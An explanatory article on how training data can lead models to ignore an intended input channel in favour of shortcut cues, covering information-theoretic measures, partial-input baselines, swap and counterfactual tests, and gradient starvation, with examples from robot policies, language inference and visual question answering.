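# How training data can make a model rely on the intended input

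## What does it mean for a model to rely on the intended input?

Many machine-learning models receive several inputs at once. A language model may get a question and a document that should answer it, and a robot controller may get a camera image and a written instruction. The designer usually wants one input to determine the output, but the training examples do not specify which one. If a model can get the examples right without that input, it may learn to ignore it.

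In robotics, a vision-language-action model is a program, or policy, that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. People usually record the training data by steering a robot through one task repeatedly in one fixed scene. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as a result, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet" when a cabinet is in view and "pick up the bottle" when a bottle is. If this were always true, a policy could complete every cabinet task in training by opening whatever cabinet it sees, without using the instruction. It would also pass any test that reuses the same scenes. The fault would appear only when someone asked for something else, such as putting a cup on top of the cabinet, and the robot opened the door.

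### Channels, shortcuts and reliance

An input channel is one distinguishable source of information that a model receives, such as the instruction, the image or a retrieved document. The designer wants one of these, the intended channel, to determine the output. In the cabinet case the intended channel is the instruction, although the robot still needs the image to find the handle. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the visual information that the task requires from an irrelevant cue in the image. The intended policy combines the required visual information with the instruction, while the shortcut policy uses the irrelevant cue instead of the instruction.

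A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right output in the training data but is not what the designer wants the model to use. Reliance is how far a trained model's output changes when one channel changes and the others stay fixed. Statisticians use a similar measure. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) take a trained model, replace one of its inputs with values from other randomly chosen examples, and divide the new expected loss by the old one. (The loss measures how wrong the outputs are, and training tries to reduce it.) A ratio of 2 means that scrambling the input doubles the loss, and a ratio of 1 means no reliance by this measure. The ratio measures only changes in performance, so it would also be 1 for a model that responds to the input but whose outputs don't get worse on average when the input is scrambled.

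### The intended solution among those that fit

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard statement of the idea that a model can fit its data without learning the intended solution. The paper sorts decision rules, or ways of getting from input to output, into nested groups. Only some of all possible rules solve the training examples, and only some of those also solve new examples from the same distribution, which is what an ordinary held-out test set contains. This smallest group includes both the intended solution and the shortcuts, which give different results only on data that differ systematically from the training data.

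Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve these pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A small fully connected network learned the location rule. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once location no longer matched the category. Nothing in the training set showed that the designers wanted the network to use shape. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have learned the location rule, so the result depended on the architecture as well as the data.

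Which solution counts as intended is, in their words, "in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with photographs of birds. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background is a misleading cue if the designer wants a model to classify birds by their own features, but the feathers are the misleading cue if the designer wants it to classify them by habitat. The paper also distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of a dataset, from a shortcut, which arises when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. Other writers call the cue itself a shortcut whether or not any model uses it, which is convenient when describing a dataset that nobody has trained a model on yet.

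Researchers have not settled on a stricter definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) contrasts two definitions. Under the first, a feature is a shortcut if it gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails when the distribution shifts. Under the second, it is a shortcut if its correlation with the answer is not causal. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a third definition, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part adds information about the answer beyond the core part during training, but adds none once the model is in use.

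This last definition does not cover the cabinet example. The instruction alone determines the correct task, so seeing a cabinet adds no information about which task to choose, in training or afterwards, and would not count as spurious. The problem with the cabinet data is redundancy, since the instruction and the sight of the cabinet both identify the task and a model could use either. To detect this, we have to reverse the condition and ask what information the intended input adds to everything else.

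### How many bits the intended channel adds

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Conditional mutual information is the number of bits that one variable tells about another to someone who already knows a third. Let Y be the correct output, C the intended channel and S everything else the model receives. Then

I(Y;C|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|C,S).

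Here H(Y|S) is the uncertainty about the correct output that remains for someone who knows S, and H(Y|C,S) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows both C and S. The difference is how much learning C reduces the uncertainty of someone who already knows S.

The quantity is symmetric in Y and C, so it also equals H(C|S) − H(C|S,Y). When C takes discrete values, as a written instruction does, the subtracted term cannot be negative, and therefore

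I(Y;C|S) ≤ H(C|S).

Once S is known, the intended channel can add no more information to the prediction than the uncertainty that remains about the channel. If the picture already reveals the instruction, the instruction adds nothing to the prediction, however clearly it is worded.

Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, show what this means for training. They consider log loss, which charges a model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, and a model that uses only some of its inputs. With unlimited data, the expected loss splits into three parts:

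- the gap between the model's predictions and the best predictions possible from the inputs it uses
- the conditional mutual information between the answer and the inputs it leaves out, given those it uses
- the uncertainty about the answer that remains even with every input in hand.

If the model leaves out C, the middle part is I(Y;C|S), which is the full increase in loss from leaving it out. When I(Y;C|S) is zero, the best model without C reaches the same loss as the best model with it, so minimising the training loss does not favour either model.

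A channel is necessary if no model could reach the lowest possible loss on the training distribution without it. For log loss, C is necessary exactly when I(Y;C|S) is above zero. *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem* (John, Kohavi and Pfleger, 1994) is an earlier source for this idea. It calls a feature strongly relevant if removing it always lowers accuracy, and weakly relevant if it can help but something else can replace it. In one of its examples, the answer depends on two binary features, X1 and X2, and another feature, X4, is always the opposite of X2. X1 is strongly relevant, while X2 and X4 are weakly relevant because either can be removed as long as the other stays. The instruction and the cabinet are related in the same way as X2 and X4.

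Whether an input is necessary can depend on whether performance is measured by log loss or accuracy. Brown and colleagues note that the smallest set of inputs that gives the best accuracy may be smaller than the set that gives the best likelihood. For example, an instruction that raised the probability of the correct action from 60% to 90% would lower the log loss, but a policy that always picks the most likely action would behave the same with or without it.

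Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, apply the bound to robots. If the uncertainty about the instruction, given the image, is at most ε, then the best image-only policy has a loss at most ε higher than that of the best policy that also reads instructions. To estimate ε, they trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a single video frame. The remaining uncertainty was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, effectively zero, on a ten-task set from LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, and 0.072 on their own pick-and-place data, which has 75 instructions.

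The second figure is surprisingly low. Each pick-and-place scene holds four objects, with one chosen at random as the target, so the opening frame should leave about two bits of uncertainty about the target. The likely explanation is that the frames came from random points in each recording, and a frame that shows the gripper closing on an object reveals the task. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying imbalance, which is that a recording of T frames contains T images and T actions but only one instruction. An average over frames can therefore be near zero even when the instruction is indispensable at the start. A classifier that has memorised its training scenes would also report less uncertainty than one seeing them for the first time.

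### Two instructions and a lamp

In a simple example, a robot receives one of two equally likely instructions, "open the cabinet" or "pick up the bottle", and the correct action is always the instructed one. Both objects are within reach. A lamp in the background matches the instruction (on for the cabinet, off for the bottle) with probability p, where p is at least one half. Nothing else in the scene indicates which instruction was given.

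A policy that sees only the scene can do no better than follow the lamp, and it is right with probability p. The uncertainty that the scene leaves is the binary entropy of p,

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

The instruction removes all of this uncertainty because it is equivalent to the correct action here. So I(Y;C|S) = h(p), and since H(C|S) is also h(p), the instruction adds as much information as the bound allows.

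| Probability p that the scene matches the instruction | Errors of a scene-only policy per 1,000 examples | Bits the instruction adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 1 |

The instruction's value in bits rises faster than the error rate of a scene-only policy. When 5% of the data has mismatched scenes, the instruction already has more than a quarter of its maximum value. But very few examples carry the signal. At p = 0.99, if the policy's confidence is well calibrated, its loss is less than 0.02 bits on each matching example and about 6.6 bits on each mismatched one, so the 1% of examples that are mismatched account for roughly four fifths of its total loss.

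At p = 1, two of the four pairings of instruction and lamp never occur in training. A policy that handles the other two correctly makes no errors in training, whatever it would do when the instruction and lamp conflict. Four deterministic policies therefore fit the training data equally well. One follows the instruction, and another follows the lamp. The third opens the cabinet whenever the two conflict, and the fourth picks up the bottle whenever they conflict.

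Fisher and colleagues describe such a spread by taking all the models whose loss is within some tolerance of a reference model's and finding the lowest and highest reliance among them. If the lowest is large, every good model must use the input, whichever algorithm produced it. Suppose reliance is the rise in error rate after scrambling the instruction. At p = 1, the reliance of the perfect policies ranges from 0, for the one that follows the lamp, to 0.5, for the one that follows the instruction. At any p below 1, only the instruction-follower is perfect, so the lowest reliance rises to 0.5. But if we tolerate one percentage point of error at p = 0.99, the lamp-follower counts as a good model again, with a reliance of 0. An input can therefore be necessary for a perfect score even when ignoring it barely lowers the score.

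### Necessity, training and use

Whether the data make a channel necessary depends on the training distribution, and one can determine it before choosing a model. Whether training then finds the solution that uses the channel is a separate question, and some of the robotics papers conflate the two. When I(Y;C|S) vanishes, the inequality shows that a policy without the instruction can do equally well. Lian and colleagues go further and write that a vanishing I(Y;C|S) prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already supplies, which the inequality does not show. In their 2025 paper, Xu and colleagues reach the conclusion that the model will neglect the instruction by adding the premise that the image-only policy is simpler and training will therefore settle on it.

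That premise holds for some models and fails for others. Gerigk and colleagues trained several policies on the same two tasks, each filmed from a different camera angle, and then tested them with the angles swapped. π0 attempted the task that matched the camera angle in 99% of the swapped trials. SmolVLA never did, but it completed the instructed task in only 10% of them, so avoiding the shortcut did not mean it followed the instruction.

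Training can also fail to make a model rely on an input that the data make necessary. John and colleagues built a problem in which four binary features completely determine the answer and a fifth agrees with it 75% of the time. Standard decision-tree programs split on the fifth feature first and built worse trees than they would have without it. When a search procedure discarded features before training, the test error of one such program, C4.5, fell from 18.8% to zero. Neural networks come to rely on one cue over another for different reasons, which belong to the study of learning dynamics.

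A model can contain information from the channel without using it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines robot policies whose behaviour hardly changes with the prompt, even though a simple classifier can read the prompt's category from their internal activations with over 99% accuracy. Good use of the channel in training also doesn't guarantee good use on new inputs, since I(Y;C|S) is an average over the training distribution. In the lamp example at p = 0.5, where the scene is no help at all, a policy could follow both instructions perfectly and still fall back on some habit when given a third instruction that it has never seen.

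## How can one test whether an input is needed, and whether the model uses it?

Researchers can test whether a dataset requires a particular input by training a model without it and measuring how well that model still does the task. To find out whether a finished model uses the input, they have to change it and see whether the model's output changes. The two tests can lead to different conclusions.

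### Training on part of the input

A partial-input baseline is a model trained or tested with one input channel removed. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The label describes how the sentences relate, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal it.

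In SNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied successor, it reached 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for guessing. The cues came from the workers' habits. They often used words such as "nobody" or "sleeping" to contradict a caption, and added a purpose or a cause to write something that was possible but not certain. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*,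 ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label guess on six. On one of them, the hypothesis-only model got 86.6%, while the best published result for systems that read both sentences was 80.6%.

A similar problem arose in visual question answering. For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) asked people to write questions that would stump a "smart robot" and told them that each question must require the image. Even so, the usual answer to a "how many" question in this data is "2", which a model can learn without seeing any image, as Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) mention in *Perceptual Score*.

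Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every training and test example down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

The third step lets the new model learn whatever it can from the remaining input. The robotics equivalent is a policy trained on camera images without instructions.

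A high score on partial input means that the remaining input contains a cue, but the missing channel may still be necessary. On SNLI, the best full model that Gururangan and colleagues tested got 86.5% with both sentences, well above the 67% from the hypothesis alone, so the premise clearly helps. That model scored 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap suggests this, but the second group may also contain more examples that are hard or mislabelled for other reasons. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) likewise notes that a successful partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but not whether models use it.

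### Information that a model can use

Conditional mutual information counts all the information in an input, including information that no practical model could extract. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted film review. Encryption leaves the review's mutual information with the reviewer's opinion unchanged, but an ordinary text classifier can no longer predict the opinion.

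V-usable information, an earlier measure that they apply to datasets, takes the model into account. Let V be a family of models, such as all the models one can get by fine-tuning BERT, a language model that was then standard. Then

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Here H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach given the input X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest given an empty input. If V contains every possible function, the measure equals ordinary mutual information. To estimate it, one fine-tunes the model twice, once with the input and once with an empty string in its place, and compares the two losses on held-out examples. The difference for a single example is its pointwise V-information. A negative value means that the model did worse on that example with the input than without it.

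For BERT on SNLI, the premise and hypothesis together carry about 1.19 bits of usable information, averaged over the three labels. The hypothesis alone carries about 0.57 bits, and the premise alone carries almost none. But the premise adds about 0.62 bits (1.19 − 0.57) when the model already has the hypothesis, which is more than half of the total. So to find out whether an input is needed, one has to remove it while leaving the others in place, rather than test it alone.

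Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, built this into a set of ten unit tests for datasets. A feature passes their necessity test if the full input gives the model over 0.01 bits more than the input with that feature removed. They applied the test to 385,000 human preferences between pairs of Reddit comments. To remove the difference in length, they repeated the shorter comment until it was as long as the other. Length passed at 0.073 bits, in a dataset with only 0.117 usable bits in total. A feature can therefore be necessary even when the designer doesn't want the model to rely on it, as with length in a model meant to judge comment quality.

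These estimates depend on the models used to compute them. A value near zero may mean that the input adds nothing, or that the model is too weak to use what it adds. Overtraining also distorts the estimates. After ten passes through the SNLI training data, Ethayarajh and colleagues' estimates had dropped to their lowest point, although accuracy had barely declined.

### What a failed baseline can miss

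A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a partial-input baseline does no better than guessing. Feng and colleagues showed this by copying each SNLI example three times, giving each copy a different label, and replacing its premise with that label. A hypothesis-only model can only guess, because every hypothesis appears with all three labels, but a model with the full input can get the answer directly from the premise.

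A premise-only baseline would catch that trick, so they built a second version that hides the label from both. It places one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| Premise has C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| Premise has E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

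Each row and each column contains all three labels, so if all nine combinations are equally common, neither code word alone gives any information about the label. Together they determine it exactly, so each adds log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for a model that already has the other. No input could add more here. The model needs both sentences, but only for their code words, and it could label every example correctly without understanding either sentence. A channel can therefore be necessary as a whole just because it contains a cue.

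A similar but smaller effect appears in the real data. Feng and colleagues gave a BERT classifier the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, which means that it solved about 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one of these examples, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", the noun is "camera", and the correct label is contradiction. The model probably gets this right because boys in front of cameras tend to smile in the training captions. Finding this pattern requires both the hypothesis and the premise, but using it is not what people would call inference.

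Filtering the dataset with such baselines has the same weakness. The wrong answers in SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark, were chosen to fool a group of simple classifiers, including partial-input ones, but BERT then solved the benchmark easily from the full input. Gururangan and colleagues point out that filtering can also create new cues. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains the word "no" leaves the word in the other two classes, so it becomes evidence against contradiction. They suggest balancing the cues across labels instead.

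### Scoring each training example

A baseline for a whole dataset does not show which examples need the channel. Dong, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *VisNec*, score examples one at a time in order to select data for visual instruction tuning, the training stage in which a model learns to respond to requests about images. Their method runs each example through the model twice. The normal pass includes the image. The blind pass puts padding in the positions of the image tokens (the units in which the model receives the picture) and sets their attention mask to zero, so that nothing from the image can reach the answer. Both passes measure the model's average loss on the tokens of the reference answer. The score is then

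score = loss without the image − loss with the image.

The method divides the scores into three bands:

- **Misaligned (below zero).** The image makes the reference answer harder to predict. One example with a score of −1.21 includes the question "Is it outdoors?" with the answer "Yes", although the photo shows a furnished room.
- **Redundant (near zero).** The text is enough. An example at 0.21 asks whether a cow's horn is large or small.
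- **Vision-critical (clearly above zero).** An example at 3.47 asks for descriptions of regions that it specifies only by their coordinates.

The method sorts the questions into 20 clusters by meaning, discards every example that scores zero or less, and keeps the highest-scoring examples in each cluster. It selects within clusters because geometry problems tend to score higher than text-reading ones, so keeping the highest scores overall would favour some kinds of task.

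Dong and colleagues used this to pick 15% of LLaVA-665K, a standard training set, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model on that subset. Averaged over ten benchmarks, the subset gave 100.2% of full-data performance, compared with 94.2% for a random 15% and 97.0% for selecting by score without the clusters. However, the selected data did worse than the full set on six of the ten benchmarks, and without MM-Vet, where the gain was largest, the average would be about 99.4%. On another dataset, Vision-Flan-186K, 15% of the data gave 115.8% of full-data performance. The model improved a great deal on most benchmarks but fell from 69.6 to 65.0 on VQAv2, a revised version of the VQA data, and from 85.7 to 82.0 on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the image.

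These are all benchmark scores. The paper does not test the trained models with images removed or swapped, so it does not measure whether training on vision-critical examples made them rely more on the images. The drop on POPE is a reason not to assume that it did. Discarding wrongly labelled examples could also explain part of the improvement, whether or not the models came to rely more on the images.

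Another problem is that the blind pass shows a blank image to a model trained on real ones, whereas the baselines of Ethayarajh and colleagues train a separate model for the reduced input. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the blank image is an unfamiliar input, but argue that any systematic bias cancels out because they only compare scores within a cluster. That works if the bias is about the same for every example in the cluster. But the cutoff at zero is absolute, so the bias does not cancel there. If the unfamiliar image raises the blind loss, some redundant examples will score above zero and be kept.

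### How common unneeded inputs are

Benchmarks that show a model several images should contain only questions that need more than one of them. *ASTERISM* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked 32,688 items from 19 such public benchmarks. One image was enough for 21.2% of the items and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%, so 24.2% did not need more than one image. This share varied widely between benchmarks and reached 55.8% in MaRVL, where a model judges statements about a pair of photos.

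The audit began by removing 545 items that four open models all answered correctly from a single image in every rotation of the answer options. Two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, then examined every remaining item with and without its images, and a person settled their disagreements. Human reviewers who labelled a sample agreed with the audit in 82.6% of their answers, about as often as they agreed with each other. The count leaves out questions where the whole task is to find the right image or page, so it is on the low side. Because the audit covers test items, it gives no direct estimate for training data.

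Most of these items would have passed a question-only test, because the shortcut uses an image. A test's results depend on how it divides the input into channels, and here each image needed to be its own channel.

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding filter to build a benchmark of 1,200 visual problems. A model that can see the image and the question writes a detailed caption, with instructions not to answer the question. A second model gets the caption and the question without the image and tries five times. If it succeeds at least three times, the problem is discarded. The filter is meant to keep problems that need the picture itself, but because it tests whether text can replace the picture, it also removes problems that depend on the image's content when that content is easy to describe. Lucky guesses can also remove a problem. On a question with four options,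 independent random guesses would be right at least three times out of five in about 10% of cases. Most of the final problems have no options, but many of the source questions did.

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also filters the real images in its benchmark for visual necessity. The criterion uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike a count of correct answers, KL divergence can detect a change in the model's confidence even when its final answer stays the same.

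### Removing or swapping a channel

The simplest test of a finished model is to remove the input. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MEMLENS* with questions about long conversations that contain photos. They had replaced the names of things in the text with phrases such as "the bridge shown in" the photo, so that only the image could identify them. When they removed the evidence images but kept the text, GPT-5.4's score on 634 questions fell from 93.1% to 1.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 89.4% to 1.9%. The models could answer almost none of the questions from the text alone, so their correct answers must have depended on the images.

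A drop in accuracy after an input is removed is harder to interpret when it could have another cause. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) takes models trained on both sentences of MultiNLI and deletes the premise at test time. BERT and two similar models fell to between 35% and 36%, about the level of guessing, which the paper takes as a sign that they do not exploit cues in the hypothesis. Yet Poliak and colleagues had trained a model on the hypotheses alone and got 55.5% on the matched development set of MultiNLI, so the hypotheses do contain usable cues. BERT may have ignored them, or it may have used them when there was a premise and failed without one because it had never seen such an example. Deleting the premise at test time cannot distinguish these explanations. Training a new model on the reduced input avoids the unfamiliarity,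 but it tests a different model.

Swapping an input with one from another example avoids the need for a blank input. Fisher and colleagues' measure of reliance uses this method. To compute the perceptual score, Gat and colleagues swap in images from other test examples and measure how far accuracy falls. They divide the drop by the model's original accuracy to compare models on one task. When comparing tasks, they instead divide it by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. Across several datasets, they found that newer and more accurate models for visual question answering and visual dialogue tended to depend less on the image than their predecessors, and that the higher accuracy came partly from better use of the text.

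Each image in a swap test looks normal, but its pairing with the question may not, as when a question about a cat comes with a photo of an empty road. *SHAPE* (2022) raises a second problem, which is that some replacement images come from examples with the same correct answer and others from examples with a different one. These two kinds of swap push accuracy in opposite directions, so their effects can partly cancel in the average. The paper therefore scores them separately.

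Because deletion and swapping fail in different ways, it is reassuring when they agree. Cho and colleagues used both on 23 open models. They measured how much accuracy each model gained from seeing all the images rather than the question alone, and then what share of that gain it recovered when it saw only one image. With both methods, the share was much higher on items that the audit had rejected than on those it had kept. When the other images were greyed out, the median model recovered 78% of the gain on rejected items and 18% on kept items. When they were replaced with images from other items, the figures were 65% and 14%.

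One can also replace an input with content that is relevant but wrong. Yan and colleagues let models request lines or highlights on an image while reasoning, and a separate program returned the edited image. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.5% when it reasoned in text, 43.8% when it received the edited images, and 39.3% when the program returned deliberately corrupted ones. The correct edits barely improved accuracy, but the drop with corrupted images shows that o3 relied on the images it received.

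### Setting the signal against the cue

Deleting or swapping a channel can show that it matters to the model, but not what information the model takes from it. In the code-word dataset, swapping premises would reduce accuracy to chance, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model understands the premises.

A crossed test pairs the intended signal with a cue that pointed elsewhere in training, so that the two call for different outputs. In the lamp example at p = 1, where four policies fit the training data perfectly, a crossed test uses the two combinations of scene and instruction missing from training and counts the instructed action as correct. A swap test instead gives each scene a random instruction and still counts the original action as correct.

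| Policy | Errors after swapping instructions | "Open the cabinet", lamp off | "Pick up the bottle", lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the instruction | 50% | right | right |
| Follows the lamp | 0% | wrong | wrong |
| Opens the cabinet if they conflict | 25% | right | wrong |
| Picks up the bottle if they conflict | 25% | wrong | right |

Even the policy that follows every instruction has an error rate of only 50% in the swap test, since half of the random instructions are the same as the original. The last two policies have the same results in that test, and also in a crossed test that reports only average accuracy. Reporting each combination separately shows the difference between them. It also helps to record what the model did when it failed. For example, SmolVLA's low success rate with swapped camera angles would not by itself have shown that it avoided the shortcut.

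Building a crossed test requires knowing or guessing the cue. A model can pass by using the intended signal or by using another cue that still agrees with that signal in the test. *Auditing Failure Attribution* changes fewer things at once. It examines language models that act as judges and look for the error in a record of an AI agent's actions. The test moves one cue in the record and leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. The paper also measures accuracy, because a judge may depend on the cue without following it to its new place.

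The reverse experiment changes only the intended signal. According to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), earlier researchers proposed this for language inference, to test whether models that receive both sentences ignore the premise. Zhu and colleagues do it with images. Each of their 687 pairs has one question and two almost identical pictures, with a small edit that changes the correct answer, such as an extra object or a different number on a label. They report how often a model gets both pictures right. They also report a collapse rate, which is how often the model gives the same answer for both pictures when it gets at least one right.

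| Model | Both pictures right | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6% | 5.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 50.6% |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, gave the same answer twice in half of the pairs where it had shown some competence. Kimi K2.6 almost never did, but it solved fewer than half of the pairs, so a model can change its answer when the image changes and still be wrong. Blank answers don't count as collapses, which can also make the collapse rate look better. A model that repeats its answer may have processed the image but failed to detect the edit. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found fewer collapses when the edits were easier to see.

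They then showed some models the second picture in the same conversation, after the model had answered the question about the first. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 49.3% of the pairs this way, compared with 80.2% when it saw the pictures separately. The second picture and the question were the same in both tests, but the conversation also included the model's earlier answer, which was wrong for the second picture.

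## Why does training favour the wrong input even when the right one is available?

Models can neglect an intended input that predicts the answer perfectly and follow a cue that is often wrong, even when that cue alone cannot solve the training data. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They assigned each class a texture and laid a semi-transparent texture over every photograph. The label was always the object's class, but the texture matched that class in only 75% of the training images. They trained two networks from scratch and tested them on images whose object and texture disagreed. On average, the networks predicted the texture's class 74.7% of the time and the object's class 8.8% of the time.

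These networks were also poor at recognising objects. Even when the texture matched the object no more often than chance in training, they named the object correctly in only 30.5% of the conflicting images. At that stage of training, relying on the texture gave the right answer far more often than relying on the object, although only the object was always a correct cue. So a cue's reliability matters, but so does how easily the model can extract it.

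### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these two properties predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how reliably a cue indicates the correct label in the training set. Availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from its input. To vary them independently, they generated artificial data:

1. Each example has a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ for one label and on −μ for the other. The best guess from one feature alone is its sign.
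2. The value of μ sets the predictivity, since the sign is right more often when the two centres are further apart. The core feature's sign is right 90% of the time (μ is about 1.28), and the shortcut's sign is never right more often than that.
3. The network sees only a list of 100 numbers. To produce it, each feature multiplies its own random direction in 100-dimensional space and an amplification factor, and the two results are added together.

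Amplifying the shortcut makes it more available but adds no information, because one can recover both features exactly at any amplification. Hermann and colleagues also varied availability by passing a feature through a small random network, so that a model would have to undo the transformation to use the feature.

They then gave each trained network a grid of 900 combinations of the two features and recorded its decisions. Reliance on the shortcut is how closely the decisions follow the shortcut's sign, minus how closely they follow the core feature's sign, on a scale from −1 to 1. Even an ideal classifier may use the shortcut a little, because the shortcut can add some information, so they subtracted the ideal classifier's reliance to get the shortcut bias.

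When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied too much on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. In one setting, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. The ideal classifier for that data gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut, but the networks were clearly biased toward the shortcut, and deeper networks were more biased.

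Linear models showed little shortcut bias, but adding a single hidden layer with a ReLU or tanh nonlinearity was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also prove a version of this for very wide two-layer networks: availability creates the bias if the network uses ReLU, but not if it is linear. They call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. That claim goes further than the proof, which covers only two layers and relies on several approximations, though the experiments with deeper networks are consistent with the claim.

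The effect also appears in pictures. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, used the colour of each as a feature, and made one shape larger than the other. ResNet-18, a common image network, relied too much on the larger shape's colour even when it was less predictive. This may partly explain why image classifiers often rely on the background, which usually fills more of the picture than the object does.

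Even when two cues are equally predictive, a model may consistently rely on one of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, to train an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. Colour and shape predicted the reward equally well, but in new mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time. A model's architecture also affects which cue it follows, as it did for the robot policies π0 and SmolVLA.

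### How a fast cue uses up the error signal

Availability affects the result partly because all the cues learn from the same errors. The lamp example, in which a background lamp usually matches the robot's instruction, shows how this works. Let C be +1 for "open the cabinet" and −1 for "pick up the bottle". Let L be +10 when the lamp is on and −10 when it is off, so that the lamp is the more available cue. A simple policy computes

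f = w_C × C + w_L × L

and opens the cabinet with probability 1/(1 + e^(−f)). Both weights start at zero. Under log loss, also known as cross-entropy loss, each example changes each weight in proportion to

(correct action) × (value of the cue) × (1 − probability of the correct action),

where the correct action is +1 for the cabinet and −1 for the bottle.

The last factor, the error signal, is the same for both weights. It starts at 0.5 because the policy initially chooses at random. If the lamp always matches the instruction, the lamp's weight grows ten times as fast as the instruction's. The lamp's value is also ten times as large, so the lamp contributes 100 times as much to f. By the time the policy gives the correct action a probability of 99%, the error signal has fallen to 0.01, so both weights change 50 times more slowly than at the start. The instruction still supplies only about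 1% of f. If the lamp now contradicts the instruction, the policy follows the lamp with about 99% confidence. Further training makes the policy more confident but leaves the 100-to-1 ratio unchanged.

Researchers call this gradient starvation. Hermann and colleagues credit Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) with a theoretical account in which minimising cross-entropy captures some predictive features and leaves others unlearned.

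The policy in this example is linear, yet Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models. This is likely because the two features in their data are sometimes wrong on different examples, so one particular weighting gives the lowest loss, and a linear model can keep moving toward it. When the lamp always matches, many weightings can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so no errors remain to correct the early imbalance.

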